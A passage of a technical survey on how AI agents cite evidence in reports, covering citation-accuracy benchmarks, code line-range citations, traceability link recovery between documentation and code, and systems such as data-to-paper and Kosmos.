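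The program first turns a report into pairs of claims and citations. It parses the formatting as a tree, so it can recognise numbered references, footnotes and ordinary links without using a language model. It then splits the text into sentences and applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that has none. If a report says "Sales rose. Costs fell. [3]", the program pairs both sentences with source 3. Many writers use citations this way, but if the agent cited source 3 only for the claim about costs, the sentence about sales may count as an error that the agent did not make.

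Each pair then goes through three tests. Link Works checks that the address opens. For Relevant Content, a language model judges whether the page, cut to 5,000 characters, is on the same topic as the claim. For Fact Check, a model judges whether the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. A claim fails this test if the page contradicts it or does not mention it, or if the model is uncertain. The success column in the table gives the share of queries that produced valid citations, and the other columns give the share of pairs that passed.

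| Model | Success (%) | Link Works (%) | Relevant Content (%) | Fact Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
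| Pixtral Large | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Links in GPT-5.4's reports usually open pages on the right topic, but fewer than half of those pages support the sentence that cites them. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

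Small differences between models are unreliable. The paper reports 130 queries, but every success rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, and 83.3 per cent is impossible with 130 queries, so each model may have answered only 30. The judge is also a language model, which the researchers adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. On AttributionBench, an earlier benchmark they cite, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80 per cent (macro-F1) at deciding whether a source supports a claim. Errors of that size can't easily explain the gap between the relevance and accuracy scores, at least for models like GPT-5.4.

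Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls an agent could make. With a limit of two calls, GPT-5.4 passed Fact Check on 78.6 per cent of pairs. Its pass rate fell to 45.9 per cent with ten calls and 16.7 per cent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent between two and 150 calls. The average fall for the two models was 42 percentage points, reported in the paper as "42%". Scores for links and topics stayed above 92 per cent throughout.

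The researchers think too much material overwhelms the model when it combines facts from different pages. That is a plausible explanation, but agents that search more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment did not hold the claims constant. If overload is the cause, an agent summarising dozens of logs would do better to record the locator for each figure as it reads the file.

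### Claims traced to tool outputs

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 198 questions from real users of a cryptocurrency assistant. The models called market-data services and ran code as well as searching the web. Another model then split each answer into claims and looked for support in everything the tools had returned. A claim is "exact" if it appears directly in a tool output, "derived" if it follows from the outputs by aggregation or simple reasoning, as the mean loss in the warm-up report does, and "fabricated" if no output supports it.

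For GPT-5.2, 66.4 per cent of claims were exact, 32.0 per cent derived and 1.6 per cent fabricated. The fabricated share ranged from 1.2 per cent for GLM 4.7 to 5.5 per cent for GPT OSS 120B. Derived claims made up 23 to 33 per cent of each model's claims, so a link to a single record would often not be enough in this kind of report.

These figures look far better than those for deep-research agents, but the two sets are not directly comparable because the questions and judges differ. GPT-5.2 failed Fact Check on 41 per cent of its pairs, yet fewer than 2 per cent of its claims about cryptocurrencies were fabricated. In Fact Check, support must come from the cited page, while Eswaran and colleagues accept support from any tool output. An agent that reports a real price but cites the wrong source for it would fail the first test and pass the second, so misattribution may explain some of the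 gap.

Eswaran and colleagues also report "citation preciseness", which is easy to confuse with citation precision. It is the share of claims that carry a citation, whether or not the source supports the claim. GPT-5.2 scored 95.5 per cent.

A number can appear in a tool output and still be the wrong one to use. In one example, a model gave a token's highest-ever price as $0.195 without mentioning that another of its tools had returned $0.1812. This failure occurred in 5.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers. Similarly, when a project folder contains both an old result file and a new one, a model can report the loss from one without mentioning that the other gives a different value.

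### File-and-line citations for code

Arafat (2025) built a system that answers questions about Python projects and cites line ranges, and tested it with 180 questions about 30 projects. The system first splits the code into functions, classes and methods and stores the file and line range of each piece. For each question, it ranks the pieces by two scores, one for shared words and one for similar meaning, because a developer may ask about "authentication" when the function is called verify_credentials.

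The system then follows import statements, the lines by which one file uses code from another. In a question about Werkzeug, a web library, the search ranked the routing code first but the definition of the relevant error only 18th. Because the routing file imports the error, the system added 0.25 to the definition's score of 0.43, which moved the definition to third place. With this step, the share of multi-file questions for which the citations covered all the relevant files rose from 58 to 82 per cent.

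The best pieces go into the prompt, up to about 12,000 characters, and the model must cite them in the form [file:start-end]. A program extracts each citation and checks that it overlaps a piece that was in the prompt. If the citation runs from line *a* to line *b* of a file and the piece runs from *c* to *d* of the same file, they overlap when

max(*a*, *c*) ≤ min(*b*, *d*).

In the Werkzeug example, the model cited lines 498 to 512 of map.py for its account of how the library splits up a web address. The prompt contained lines 492 to 664. These ranges overlap, so the citation passes. A citation fails if the file doesn't exist or if the prompt contained none of the cited lines. This check catches invented locations quickly and with little computation.

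The inequality does not take the claim into account. If the model had cited the same lines but written that Werkzeug ignores the web address altogether, the result would have been the same. The cited range can also be mostly wrong. A citation to lines 660 to 900 passes even though it shares only five lines with the piece in the prompt. Arafat acknowledges that the check "cannot assess correctness", because a model may cite suitable code and misinterpret it.

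The system's reported "92% citation accuracy" is the share of answers with at least one citation that passes the check, including citations the program added. In about a third of those answers, the model had supplied no valid citation, so the program appended the location of the top-ranked piece, which passes automatically because it comes from the prompt. The paper also claims "zero hallucinations", but its results for individual models show hallucination rates from 2% for DeepSeek-Coder to 19% for Mistral-7B. The claim makes sense only for locations left after the check removes the invented ones.

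For the warm-up report, the overlap test would confirm that line 40 of train.yaml was in the agent's prompt. To confirm claim 1, a program would also have to read the two values on the changed line and compare them with the sentence.

### Citations that come after the answer

Wallat and colleagues warned that a model may not have used the source it cites, even when the citation is correct. This happens by design in two of the systems above. When ChatGPT answered the ASQA questions from memory, the second pass found passages that fully supported 26.7 per cent of its statements, although the model had not been given those passages. Arafat's program adds its fallback citation after the model has finished answering.

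Van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model to find out what makes it cite, because the finished text looks the same whether or not the model used the source. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one, and told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then compared the model's scores for two ways to continue after the answer, an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

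To find the parts of the model behind this choice, they used activation patching, which copies the internal values at one point from one run into the other. They measured the effect as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's, "clean" is the run with the relevant document and "corrupted" is the run with the unrelated one. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the preference for citing.

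Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and in the question. An early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carries over to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, patching the values at that one word could restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut that runs alongside the computation of the answer.

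They could also change how the model cited sources. A 20 per cent boost to the parts of the model that favour citation restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the parts that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same kind of boost raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

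The study tested one small model on one-sentence documents, and larger models may work differently. The researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share some steps. Matching names would be an unreliable way for agents to choose which artifact to cite, though, because logs from ten runs of the same script contain the same file names, settings and test names, and only one of them may support the claim.

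### What tests on prose leave out

None of these benchmarks measures how well a model cites diffs or the logs of its own runs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE does not cover code completion or mathematical reasoning. The program in *Cited but Not Verified* deletes blocks of code before it looks for citations, and the agents tested cite public web pages, not an organisation's own files. Arafat's questions are about what code does, so answering them requires no record of a run. The tool outputs in *CryptoAnalystBench* come closest to result files, but the benchmark's citation measure does not test whether the cited sources support the claims.

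Agents that cite code changes, logs and data can probably also produce working links to files on the right subject while getting the details wrong, and more material probably can make this worse. The benchmarks' percentages do not carry over, because a 100-word passage about the Treaty of Paris makes sense by itself, while the row "run 17, 2.24" does not show which commit or batch size produced the loss. A model that cites prose well may still choose the wrong row, and a verifier that usually checks prose may overlook the mistake.

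Some claims about artifacts are easier to check than claims about prose. A web page can express the same fact in many ways, so ALCE and *Cited but Not Verified* need a language model as judge. A test log from a known program has a fixed format, so a few lines of code can extract the number of passes and failures. Designers of a benchmark for work reports could also create the correct answers themselves. They could change one setting, run the tests, keep every file and compare the agent's report with what they know happened.

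Fact Check fails a claim if the source does not mention it, but negative claims would need a different rule. For example, the evidence for "No other file changed" is a complete list of changed files containing only train.yaml. A judge that applied the Fact Check rule literally could reject that list because it does not mention the other files, and accept a summary in which the agent had written "no other file changed".

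## Recovering links between documentation, issues and source code

If an agent delivers a report without links, somebody has to look for the evidence afterwards. Software engineers have long had the same problem with manuals, requirements and bug reports, and they call the task traceability link recovery. They take two sets of artifacts, such as the passages of a manual and the classes of a program (units of code that group data with the functions that use it), and try to find the pairs that belong together when nobody recorded them. Each such pair is a trace link.

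A trace link means that two artifacts are related, which is weaker than one supporting the other. For example, a manual passage about the warm-up should be linked to the class that sets it, even if the passage gives the wrong number of steps. According to *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026), the exact meaning of a link also depends on the kinds of artifact and on the reference answers. Link recovery can help a reader find the relevant artifacts, but someone still has to check the claim against them.

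Some industries make these links compulsory. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to keep links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. An inspector can follow a requirement to the code and tests that cover it, or trace a piece of code back to the requirement behind it. Code with no requirement behind it might do something in flight that nobody planned or tested. *Traceability Transformed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US regulators of aviation and of medical products both prescribe traceability for safety-critical systems. It adds that links made by hand take so much effort that they are typically incomplete and inaccurate, so developers often don't trust them.

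### Matching words

*Recovering Traceability Links between Code and Documentation* (2002), by Antoniol, De Lucia and colleagues, treats the task as information retrieval, the kind of matching a search engine does. The method relies on programmers giving functions, variables and classes meaningful names. The researchers tried two retrieval models, one probabilistic and one vector-based, to link C++ code to manual pages and Java code to functional requirements.

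The vector model turns each artifact into a list of weights, one for each word. A common weight for word *t* in artifact *d* is

w(*t*, *d*) = n(*t*, *d*) × log₁₀(*N* / *N*ₜ)

where n(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word occurs in the artifact, *N* is the number of artifacts and *N*ₜ is the number that contain the word. A word found in every file has a weight of zero, because log₁₀(1) = 0. The similarity of a passage *q* and a file *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

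cos(*q*, *d*) = Σ w(*t*, *q*) w(*t*, *d*) / ( √Σ w(*t*, *q*)² × √Σ w(*t*, *d*)² )

Suppose that a project has 1,000 files and its manual has a heading, "Scheduler warmup steps".

| Word | Files that contain it | Weight per use | Uses in the heading | Uses in LearningRate.java | Uses in DataLoader.java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warmup | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| steps | 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| scheduler | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
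| loader | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The weights are (2, 1, 2, 0) for the heading, (4, 3, 0, 0) for LearningRate.java and (0, 5, 0, 12) for DataLoader.java. The heading's cosine is 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 with LearningRate.java and 5 / (3 × 13) = 0.13 with DataLoader.java. If a third file sets the warm-up but its programmer called it a "ramp", the heading's cosine with that file may be zero.

*Recovering Documentation-to-Source-Code Traceability Links using Latent Semantic Indexing* (Marcus and Maletic, 2003) uses a method that can connect different words for the same thing. Latent semantic indexing puts the weight of each word in each artifact into a table *A*, with one row per word and one column per artifact. It then factorises the table as *A* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and keeps only the *k* largest values in Σ, which gives the closest *k*-dimensional approximation to the table.

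An example with three small files shows the effect. The first contains the words "warmup" and "rate", the second "ramp" and "rate", and the third "loader" and "batch". A passage containing only the word "warmup" has a cosine of 0.71 with the first file and zero with the others. The values in Σ are √3, √2 and 1, and dropping the smallest removes the dimension that separates "warmup" from "ramp". The passage's cosine is then 1 with both of the first two files, because they share the word "rate", and still zero with the third. The drawback is that the passage no longer matches the first file better than the second, although only the first contains "warmup".

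In a retrospective on the 2002 paper, Antoniol, Canfora and De Lucia (2025) credit it with opening the way for information retrieval in software engineering. Industry has been slow to adopt the technique. Lin and colleagues report that on industrial-sized datasets, word matching often finds more than 90 per cent of the links only at extremely low precision.

### Training a model on pairs of text and code

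Lin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, to decide whether a text and a piece of code belong together. Their system, T-BERT, starts from a version of BERT that Microsoft had trained on source code. Few projects have enough known links to train such a model, so T-BERT first learns an easier task: telling whether a comment describes a given function, using 824,342 Python functions with their comments. It then trains on real links between bug reports and code changes.

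The study compared three designs. The "single" design reads the text and the code together. The "siamese" design reads them separately with the same model and compares the resulting lists of numbers, while the "twin" design does this with two different models. For 200 passages and 1,000 classes, the single design reads 200,000 pairs. The siamese design reads each of the 1,200 passages and classes once, and comparing the resulting lists takes little computation. The single design was the most accurate, but the siamese one came close in much less time.

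The best version of T-BERT achieved a mean average precision that was, on average, 60.31 per cent higher than the vector model's across three open-source projects. Mean average precision is higher when the true links are near the top of the ranked list. If a bug report has two true links and they rank first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

### Retrieval followed by a yes-or-no question

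Large language models can judge whether a pair is linked without special training, but asking about every pair is expensive. *R2Code* (2026) describes a common solution, in which a search program picks a few candidates for the language model to assess. LiSSA, which Fuchß, Hey and colleagues presented in 2025, works this way. An embedding model turns each artifact into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists with high cosine similarity even if they share few words. LiSSA takes the 20 files closest to each requirement and asks a language model, in separate queries, whether each one has a traceability link to it. With 200 passages and 1,000 files, this makes 4,000 questions instead of 200,000.

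The language model can only link a requirement to files that the search retrieves, so the whole system can't find more of the true links than the search results include. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, measured this limit on three Java projects. The closest 20 files included 80.5 per cent of the true links in eTour, a tourism system, but only 53.1 per cent in iTrust, a healthcare system, and 44.8 per cent in Dronology, which controls drones.

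One requirement in eTour describes a tourist leaving feedback about a site, and the reference answers link it to six files. Retrieval followed by classification found two of them, both with wording close to the requirement. One of the files it missed, SiteTableModel, contains none of the words "feedback", "visit", "rating" or "comment". In another, ControlData, only 30 of the 281 lines concern visits.

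### The base-rate problem

True links are rare among all possible pairs, so a tool with a low error rate can still return mostly wrong answers. Suppose a project has 200 manual passages and 1,000 classes, which make 200,000 pairs, 300 of which are true links. A tool that finds 90 per cent of the true links and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other pairs would return 270 true links and about 2,000 false ones.

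| | Pairs | Tool accepts |
|---|---|---|
| True links | 300 | 270 |
| Other pairs | 199,700 | 1,997 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,267 |

Its precision is 270 / 2,267, or about 12 per cent. In general, if π is the share of pairs that are true links, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

For half of the returned links to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.135 per cent.

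A tool with 12 per cent precision can still help an analyst who would otherwise have to check every pair, because the 2,267 pairs it returns are about 1 per cent of the total. Banerjee and colleagues therefore give more weight to recall, since finding a missed link can mean searching everything again. But if the tool attached evidence to a report automatically, a reader who opened the links would find about seven wrong ones for every right one.

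Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when a tool finds no true links. A tool that rejected every pair in this example would be 99.85 per cent accurate. *ReqToCode* (2026) quotes a validation accuracy of 98.87 per cent for TVR, a system that links requirements in the car industry. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested pairs were true links.

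### Linking manuals to code in two new projects

*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested three language models on projects created after 1 May 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers reviewed 128 repositories and chose two with good documentation. Unity Catalog, which manages data and AI assets, has structured reference pages, and Crawl4AI, which collects web pages, has tutorials. The researchers split the documentation at its headings, dropped passages with no link to code, and linked the rest by hand to classes, functions and constants. Two of the researchers agreed closely on the links (Cohen's κ = 0.94).

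For each passage, the model received the list of code artifacts and the project's folder structure, and returned the matching artifacts. The researchers repeated this five times with the order shuffled. They compared the models with TF-IDF (the word weighting above), BM25 (another way to score matching words) and CodeBERT (the Microsoft model that T-BERT builds on, without T-BERT's further training).

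| Method | Crawl4AI: precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Unity Catalog: precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 53.2 | 69.3 |
| o3-mini | 98.5 | 58.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 64.2 |
| TF-IDF | 50.3 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 69.3 |
| BM25 | 33.4 | 65.0 | 44.1 | 12.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 |
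| CodeBERT | 22.8 | 87.7 | 36.2 | 6.4 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

The models were nearly always right about the links they returned, but they missed between a quarter and a half of the true links. On Unity Catalog, plain word matching did as well as GPT-4o and better than o3-mini. Word matching had a slight advantage in that comparison, because Alor and colleagues chose each baseline's similarity threshold to maximise its F1 on the test data. CodeBERT's scores on Unity Catalog are what a program would get by accepting every pair, of which 6.4 per cent (155 of 2,432) are true links.

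The models' high precision is also partly due to the high proportion of true links among the pairs tested. In Crawl4AI, 645 of 3,248 pairs are true links, or almost 20 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues give a range of 1 to 5 per cent for existing benchmarks that link requirements to code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 22 false links per run out of about 2,600 wrong pairs, a false-positive rate of 0.85 per cent. At that rate, and with the same recall, its precision in the example with 200,000 pairs would be 11 per cent.

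That estimate assumes that a model returns more false links when the list of candidates is longer. If it returns the same number per passage whatever the list's length, its precision would be 84 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues' results are closer to the second assumption. When GPT-5 chose from all the files at once, it returned 2.6, 2.2 and 3.3 false links per requirement in projects with 116, 184 and 226 files. But three projects of similar size can't show what happens with 1,000 classes.

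### Mistakes and missed links

Most of the models' false links came from what Alor and colleagues call implicit assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the class CosineStrategy as a special case of ChunkingStrategy because the names were similar, although nothing in the code connected them that way. It also linked a passage to a function that appears in the documentation but was not among the artifacts it received. In Unity Catalog, some services follow a common design, and the model linked others as if they followed it too. An agent could make the same mistake in a report by citing the file where a setting is usually stored without checking that the project stores it there.

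In Crawl4AI, most of the links the models missed were to classes. They found at least 98 per cent of the links to functions but only 42 to 57 per cent of those to classes. The artifact's name appeared in the passage for 45 to 49 per cent of the links they found, but for only 9 to 18 per cent of those they missed. By the same logic, the claim "raised warmup_steps in train.yaml" should be easier to trace than "made the start of training steadier".

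More context did not always help. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the whole documentation file along with the passage raised its false links in Crawl4AI from 22 to about 104 per run, many of them to code that other parts of the file describe. In Unity Catalog, the whole file raised F1 from 80.4 to 83.5 per cent. Asking for all of a project's links in a single prompt cut recall to about 3 per cent in both projects. Alor and colleagues think that limits on output length kept the model from listing most of the links. It is therefore better to trace a long report one claim at a time.

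The researchers also asked the models to explain their correct links. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged at least 97 per cent of the explanations to be correct or partly correct, but only 43 to 71 per cent to be fully correct. Most of the faults were omissions. For instance, an explanation might state that a function retrieves results but not that it returns them a page at a time.

Some documentation relates to code through a chain of artifacts. In the paper's illustrative example, a manual passage describes the setting for simultaneous requests, a function reads that setting, and the function falls back on a constant if the user has not set it. The models reproduced the whole chain in 66 to 80 per cent of cases in Unity Catalog but in only 13 to 31 per cent in Crawl4AI. They usually got both ends right, but the prompt had supplied those, so the middle steps are the better test.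 In Crawl4AI, the most common mistake in the middle of the chain was adding steps that did not belong.

The mean loss in the warm-up report depends on a similar chain. If the report linked only to a summary, the reader would have to work out the middle steps, which these models often got wrong. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Reading the whole codebase

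Since GPT-5, models can often take in all of a small project's code at once, so they no longer need the search step. Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-5 one requirement at a time together with every code file. They used a conservative prompt, taken from LiSSA, and an inclusive one that told the model to prefer false links to missed ones. In another version, a second agent criticised the proposed links and a third revised them. They also set up a debate where one agent argued for links, another argued against them, and a judge decided.

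The link counts in the table are totals for all three projects, which together have 987 true links. The last three columns are averages over the projects. F2 combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

| Method (all with GPT-5) | Links returned | True links among them | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 961 | 401 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Whole codebase, conservative prompt | 1,173 | 473 | 43.5 | 50.4 | 46.8 |
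| Whole codebase, inclusive prompt | 4,759 | 788 | 17.8 | 80.9 | 46.3 |
| Critic and reviser | 2,655 | 640 | 26.9 | 66.5 | 49.4 |
| Debate, conservative prompt | 1,741 | 571 | 35.8 | 60.2 | 50.8 |
| Debate, inclusive prompt | 3,062 | 682 | 24.5 | 71.0 | 49.5 |

With the same prompt, reading everything found 72 more true links than LiSSA at almost the same precision. The inclusive prompt found nearly twice as many true links as LiSSA, but a reviewer would have to check 3,798 more links to get the 387 extra true ones. At a minute each, that is 63 hours of work, or about ten minutes per extra true link. The debate with the inclusive prompt lowers the time per extra true link to about seven and a half minutes.

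A better model did not always improve the pipeline. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in LiSSA, average precision rose from 27.8 to 43.6 per cent but recall fell from 51.0 to 42.3 per cent, because GPT-5 accepted fewer links.

They also read the requirements and code to see why the methods failed. In iTrust, 97 of 105 use cases (descriptions of how somebody uses the system) covered a feature that other use cases also described, so the words that would identify the right file were often in a different use case. In eTour, a function returns nothing when it finds no match, but an inaccurate translation from Italian reversed the condition in its comment. This has little effect on a program that matches words, but a model that reasons about what the code does may be misled by the comment. An agent that writes its own comments could mislead a verifier in the same way, so the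 verifier should give more weight to the code than to the comments.

These three benchmarks have been public for years, so GPT-5 may have been trained on them. Alor and colleagues chose new projects to avoid this problem.

### Missing links between issues and commits

An issue is an entry in a project's tracker that reports a bug or asks for a change. Developers usually connect a commit to an issue by typing the issue's number in the commit message, as in "Fixes #214". A program can collect these numbers, which is how Lin and colleagues obtained their reference links. *Back to the Basics* (2025) also links commits to issues, using retrieval assisted by a large language model.

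Developers do not always put the issue number in the commit message. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird et al., 2009) and *The Missing Links* (Bachmann et al., 2010) found that the recorded links between bugs and their fixes are incomplete and biased. The bias matters more than the gaps, because links missing at random would still leave a fair sample. If developers leave out the number more often for certain kinds of fix, a study based on the recorded links will give a wrong picture of the rest.

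An incomplete record of links also distorts the scores of tools that recover them. Suppose a project has 300 true links and its developers recorded 200, mostly where the commit message repeats the wording of the issue. A tool that matches words returns 300 links. Of these, 190 are in the record, 50 are correct but unrecorded, and 60 are wrong.

| | Against the recorded links | Against all true links |
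|---|---|---|
| Precision | 190 / 300 = 63% | 240 / 300 = 80% |
| Recall | 190 / 200 = 95% | 240 / 300 = 80% |

The tool looks less precise than it is because the 50 unrecorded links count as errors. It also seems to miss very few links, because the hardest ones to find are missing from the reference answers too. Unrecorded links can also affect training, because T-BERT's examples of unrelated pairs are chosen at random from pairs with no recorded link, and some of these may be related.

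Links that people made by hand can also have gaps. For the eTour requirement about feedback, the reference answers include the file IDBVisitBC, which declares what a piece of code must do. They leave out DBVisitBC, which, judging by its name, is the code that does it, so GPT-5 was marked wrong for returning that file. In iTrust, 26 of the 131 use cases have no reference links. Perhaps nobody built those features, or nobody recorded the links.

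### Recording links when the work is done

*ReqToCode* points out that every recovery method, from word matching to language models, reconstructs links from finished artifacts. It proposes building links to requirements into the structure of the code instead. The usual objection is that links take too much work to maintain. *UserTrace* (2025) says that maintaining them by hand is often impractical because modern software is so large, and describes a system whose links can change along with the code. According to Banerjee and colleagues, teams often put off updating their links or never do it.

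This objection is weaker for work reports. A link from a requirement should lead to the code that currently implements that requirement, so any later change to the code can break the link. A claim about commit 3f9a concerns one fixed version, so later changes don't affect its link. An agent also has the file open when it makes the change, so recording the link takes very little extra work.

Banerjee and colleagues note that AI-written code still typically comes without explicit links to the requirements or prompts behind it. If an agent kept its files but did not record the links, true links make up a much larger share of the candidate pairs than in the example with 200,000 pairs. Five claims and the 12 files from one run make only 60 pairs. If eight of those are true links, a tool with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would return about seven true links and, on average,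 half a false one. Its precision would be 93 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the earlier example.

That calculation assumes the wrong files look different from the right one. When the logs come from repeated runs and are nearly identical, the false-positive rate could be far higher than 1 per cent, unless the agent recorded the run number when it read the loss.

Recorded links can also be wrong, and link recovery can be used to check them. A second program could search for the evidence behind each claim without access to the agent's links, and a person could then review only the claims where the two sets of links differ. This check would miss mistakes that both make, such as relying on a misleading file name.

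## Research and coding systems that attach sources to their reports

Several research and coding systems already record links between their statements and the files behind them. Most of the evidence about these links comes from the people who built the systems. Their accounts can show that a design is feasible and explain inner workings that outsiders often can't see. These accounts are weaker evidence of how often the links are right, because the builders choose the tasks, measures and examples.

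### Labelled numbers in data-to-paper

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system called data-to-paper. A person supplies a dataset, and OpenAI's ChatGPT models choose a hypothesis, write the analysis code and draft a paper in about an hour.

The program labels the numbers before a model writes about them. It keeps track of which lines of code produced each output file and how values passed from there into tables. When the model comes to write the results section, it receives the tables with a unique label on every number, and it must write each number as a hyperlink to its label. If a figure is not in any output, the model writes a formula instead. For the percentage fall in the mean loss of the warm-up report, the formula would look like this in simplified form:

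```
\num( (2.31[R1] - 2.24[R2]) / 2.31[R1] * 100,
      "percentage fall in mean loss" )
```

The program calculates the answer, 3.03, and prints it in the text, so the model does no arithmetic. A reader who clicks on the number sees a note that gives the formula and explains it. From there, links lead to the table, then the output file, and finally the lines of code that produced the file.

A rule-based check sends the text back to the model if a number has no link or if a link's target doesn't match its label. If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", and the program then abandons the whole run. These rules make it hard to fabricate a number, because an invented number has no label. They don't check the surrounding words, so "The loss rose from 2.24 to 2.31" would pass if both links were valid, even if the sentence described the numbers wrongly.

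Ifargan and colleagues also checked the papers manually. When the system chose its own research goal, 8 of 10 papers had only minor faults and 2 had fundamental errors. When they asked it to repeat a published study that compared several machine-learning models, 90 per cent of runs failed. The failure rate fell to 10 to 20 per cent when they asked for fewer models. In three further runs at the harder task, the system produced accurate papers after a person gave it just two or three one-sentence comments.

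These rates don't measure the effect of the links, because the system didn't yet have the linking feature when it wrote the papers it produced without human comments. Links on every number might not have exposed the errors. In one of the two faulty papers, the analysis was correct, but the model drew conclusions that went beyond it.

### Kosmos and the check of 102 statements

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, works on a much larger scale. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours in which many agents analyse data and read papers in parallel. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code in 166 analyses and read 1,500 papers. They share findings through a "world model", a structured store that Kosmos updates with summaries of their results. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which each statement cites either a paper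 or a Jupyter notebook, a document containing code and its output.

It is not clear how exact these citations are. In *Kosmos*, the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) promise that a user can trace every conclusion to specific lines of code or passages in the literature, but Mitchener and colleagues describe citations to a notebook or a publication. An average analysis has about 250 lines of code, so a reader given a link to the whole notebook would have to search for the relevant lines.

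To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. They published only percentages, but the counts in the table fit those percentages and add up to 102.

| Kind of statement | How the scientists judged it | Supported | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis themselves | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
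| Literature review | Searched the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation | Decided whether it followed from the report | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

The rate for interpretations is imprecise because it is based on 19 statements, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 77 per cent. It also measures something narrower than the other two rates, because the scientists had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct.

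The check was fairly lenient. The scientists could mark an analysis as supported even if their numbers differed somewhat from those in the report. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again.

The check measures whether the statements are true, not whether each citation links to the right source. The researchers told the scientists not to look through the hyperlinked citations or use them as evidence, and withheld the original code and cited papers. A true statement linked to the wrong notebook would therefore count as supported.

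A false statement can also have a correct link. Kosmos reported that in one group of mice, the proportion of a certain kind of fat had a strong negative correlation with carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak, non-significant correlation and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values of some mice. If so, a link to the notebook would lead to the code containing the mistake, and the reader would have to compare the notebook's values with the original dataset to notice it.

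A reader who confirms every number behind an interpretation must still judge the inference. In one example, a kind of fat made up 0.310 of the total in cooled mice, 0.300 in mice kept warm and 0.306 in the control group. Kosmos interpreted the difference as a sign of how the brain adapts to cold. The scientist rejected this, partly because the control group's value lay between the other two and partly because such a small change might have no effect. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

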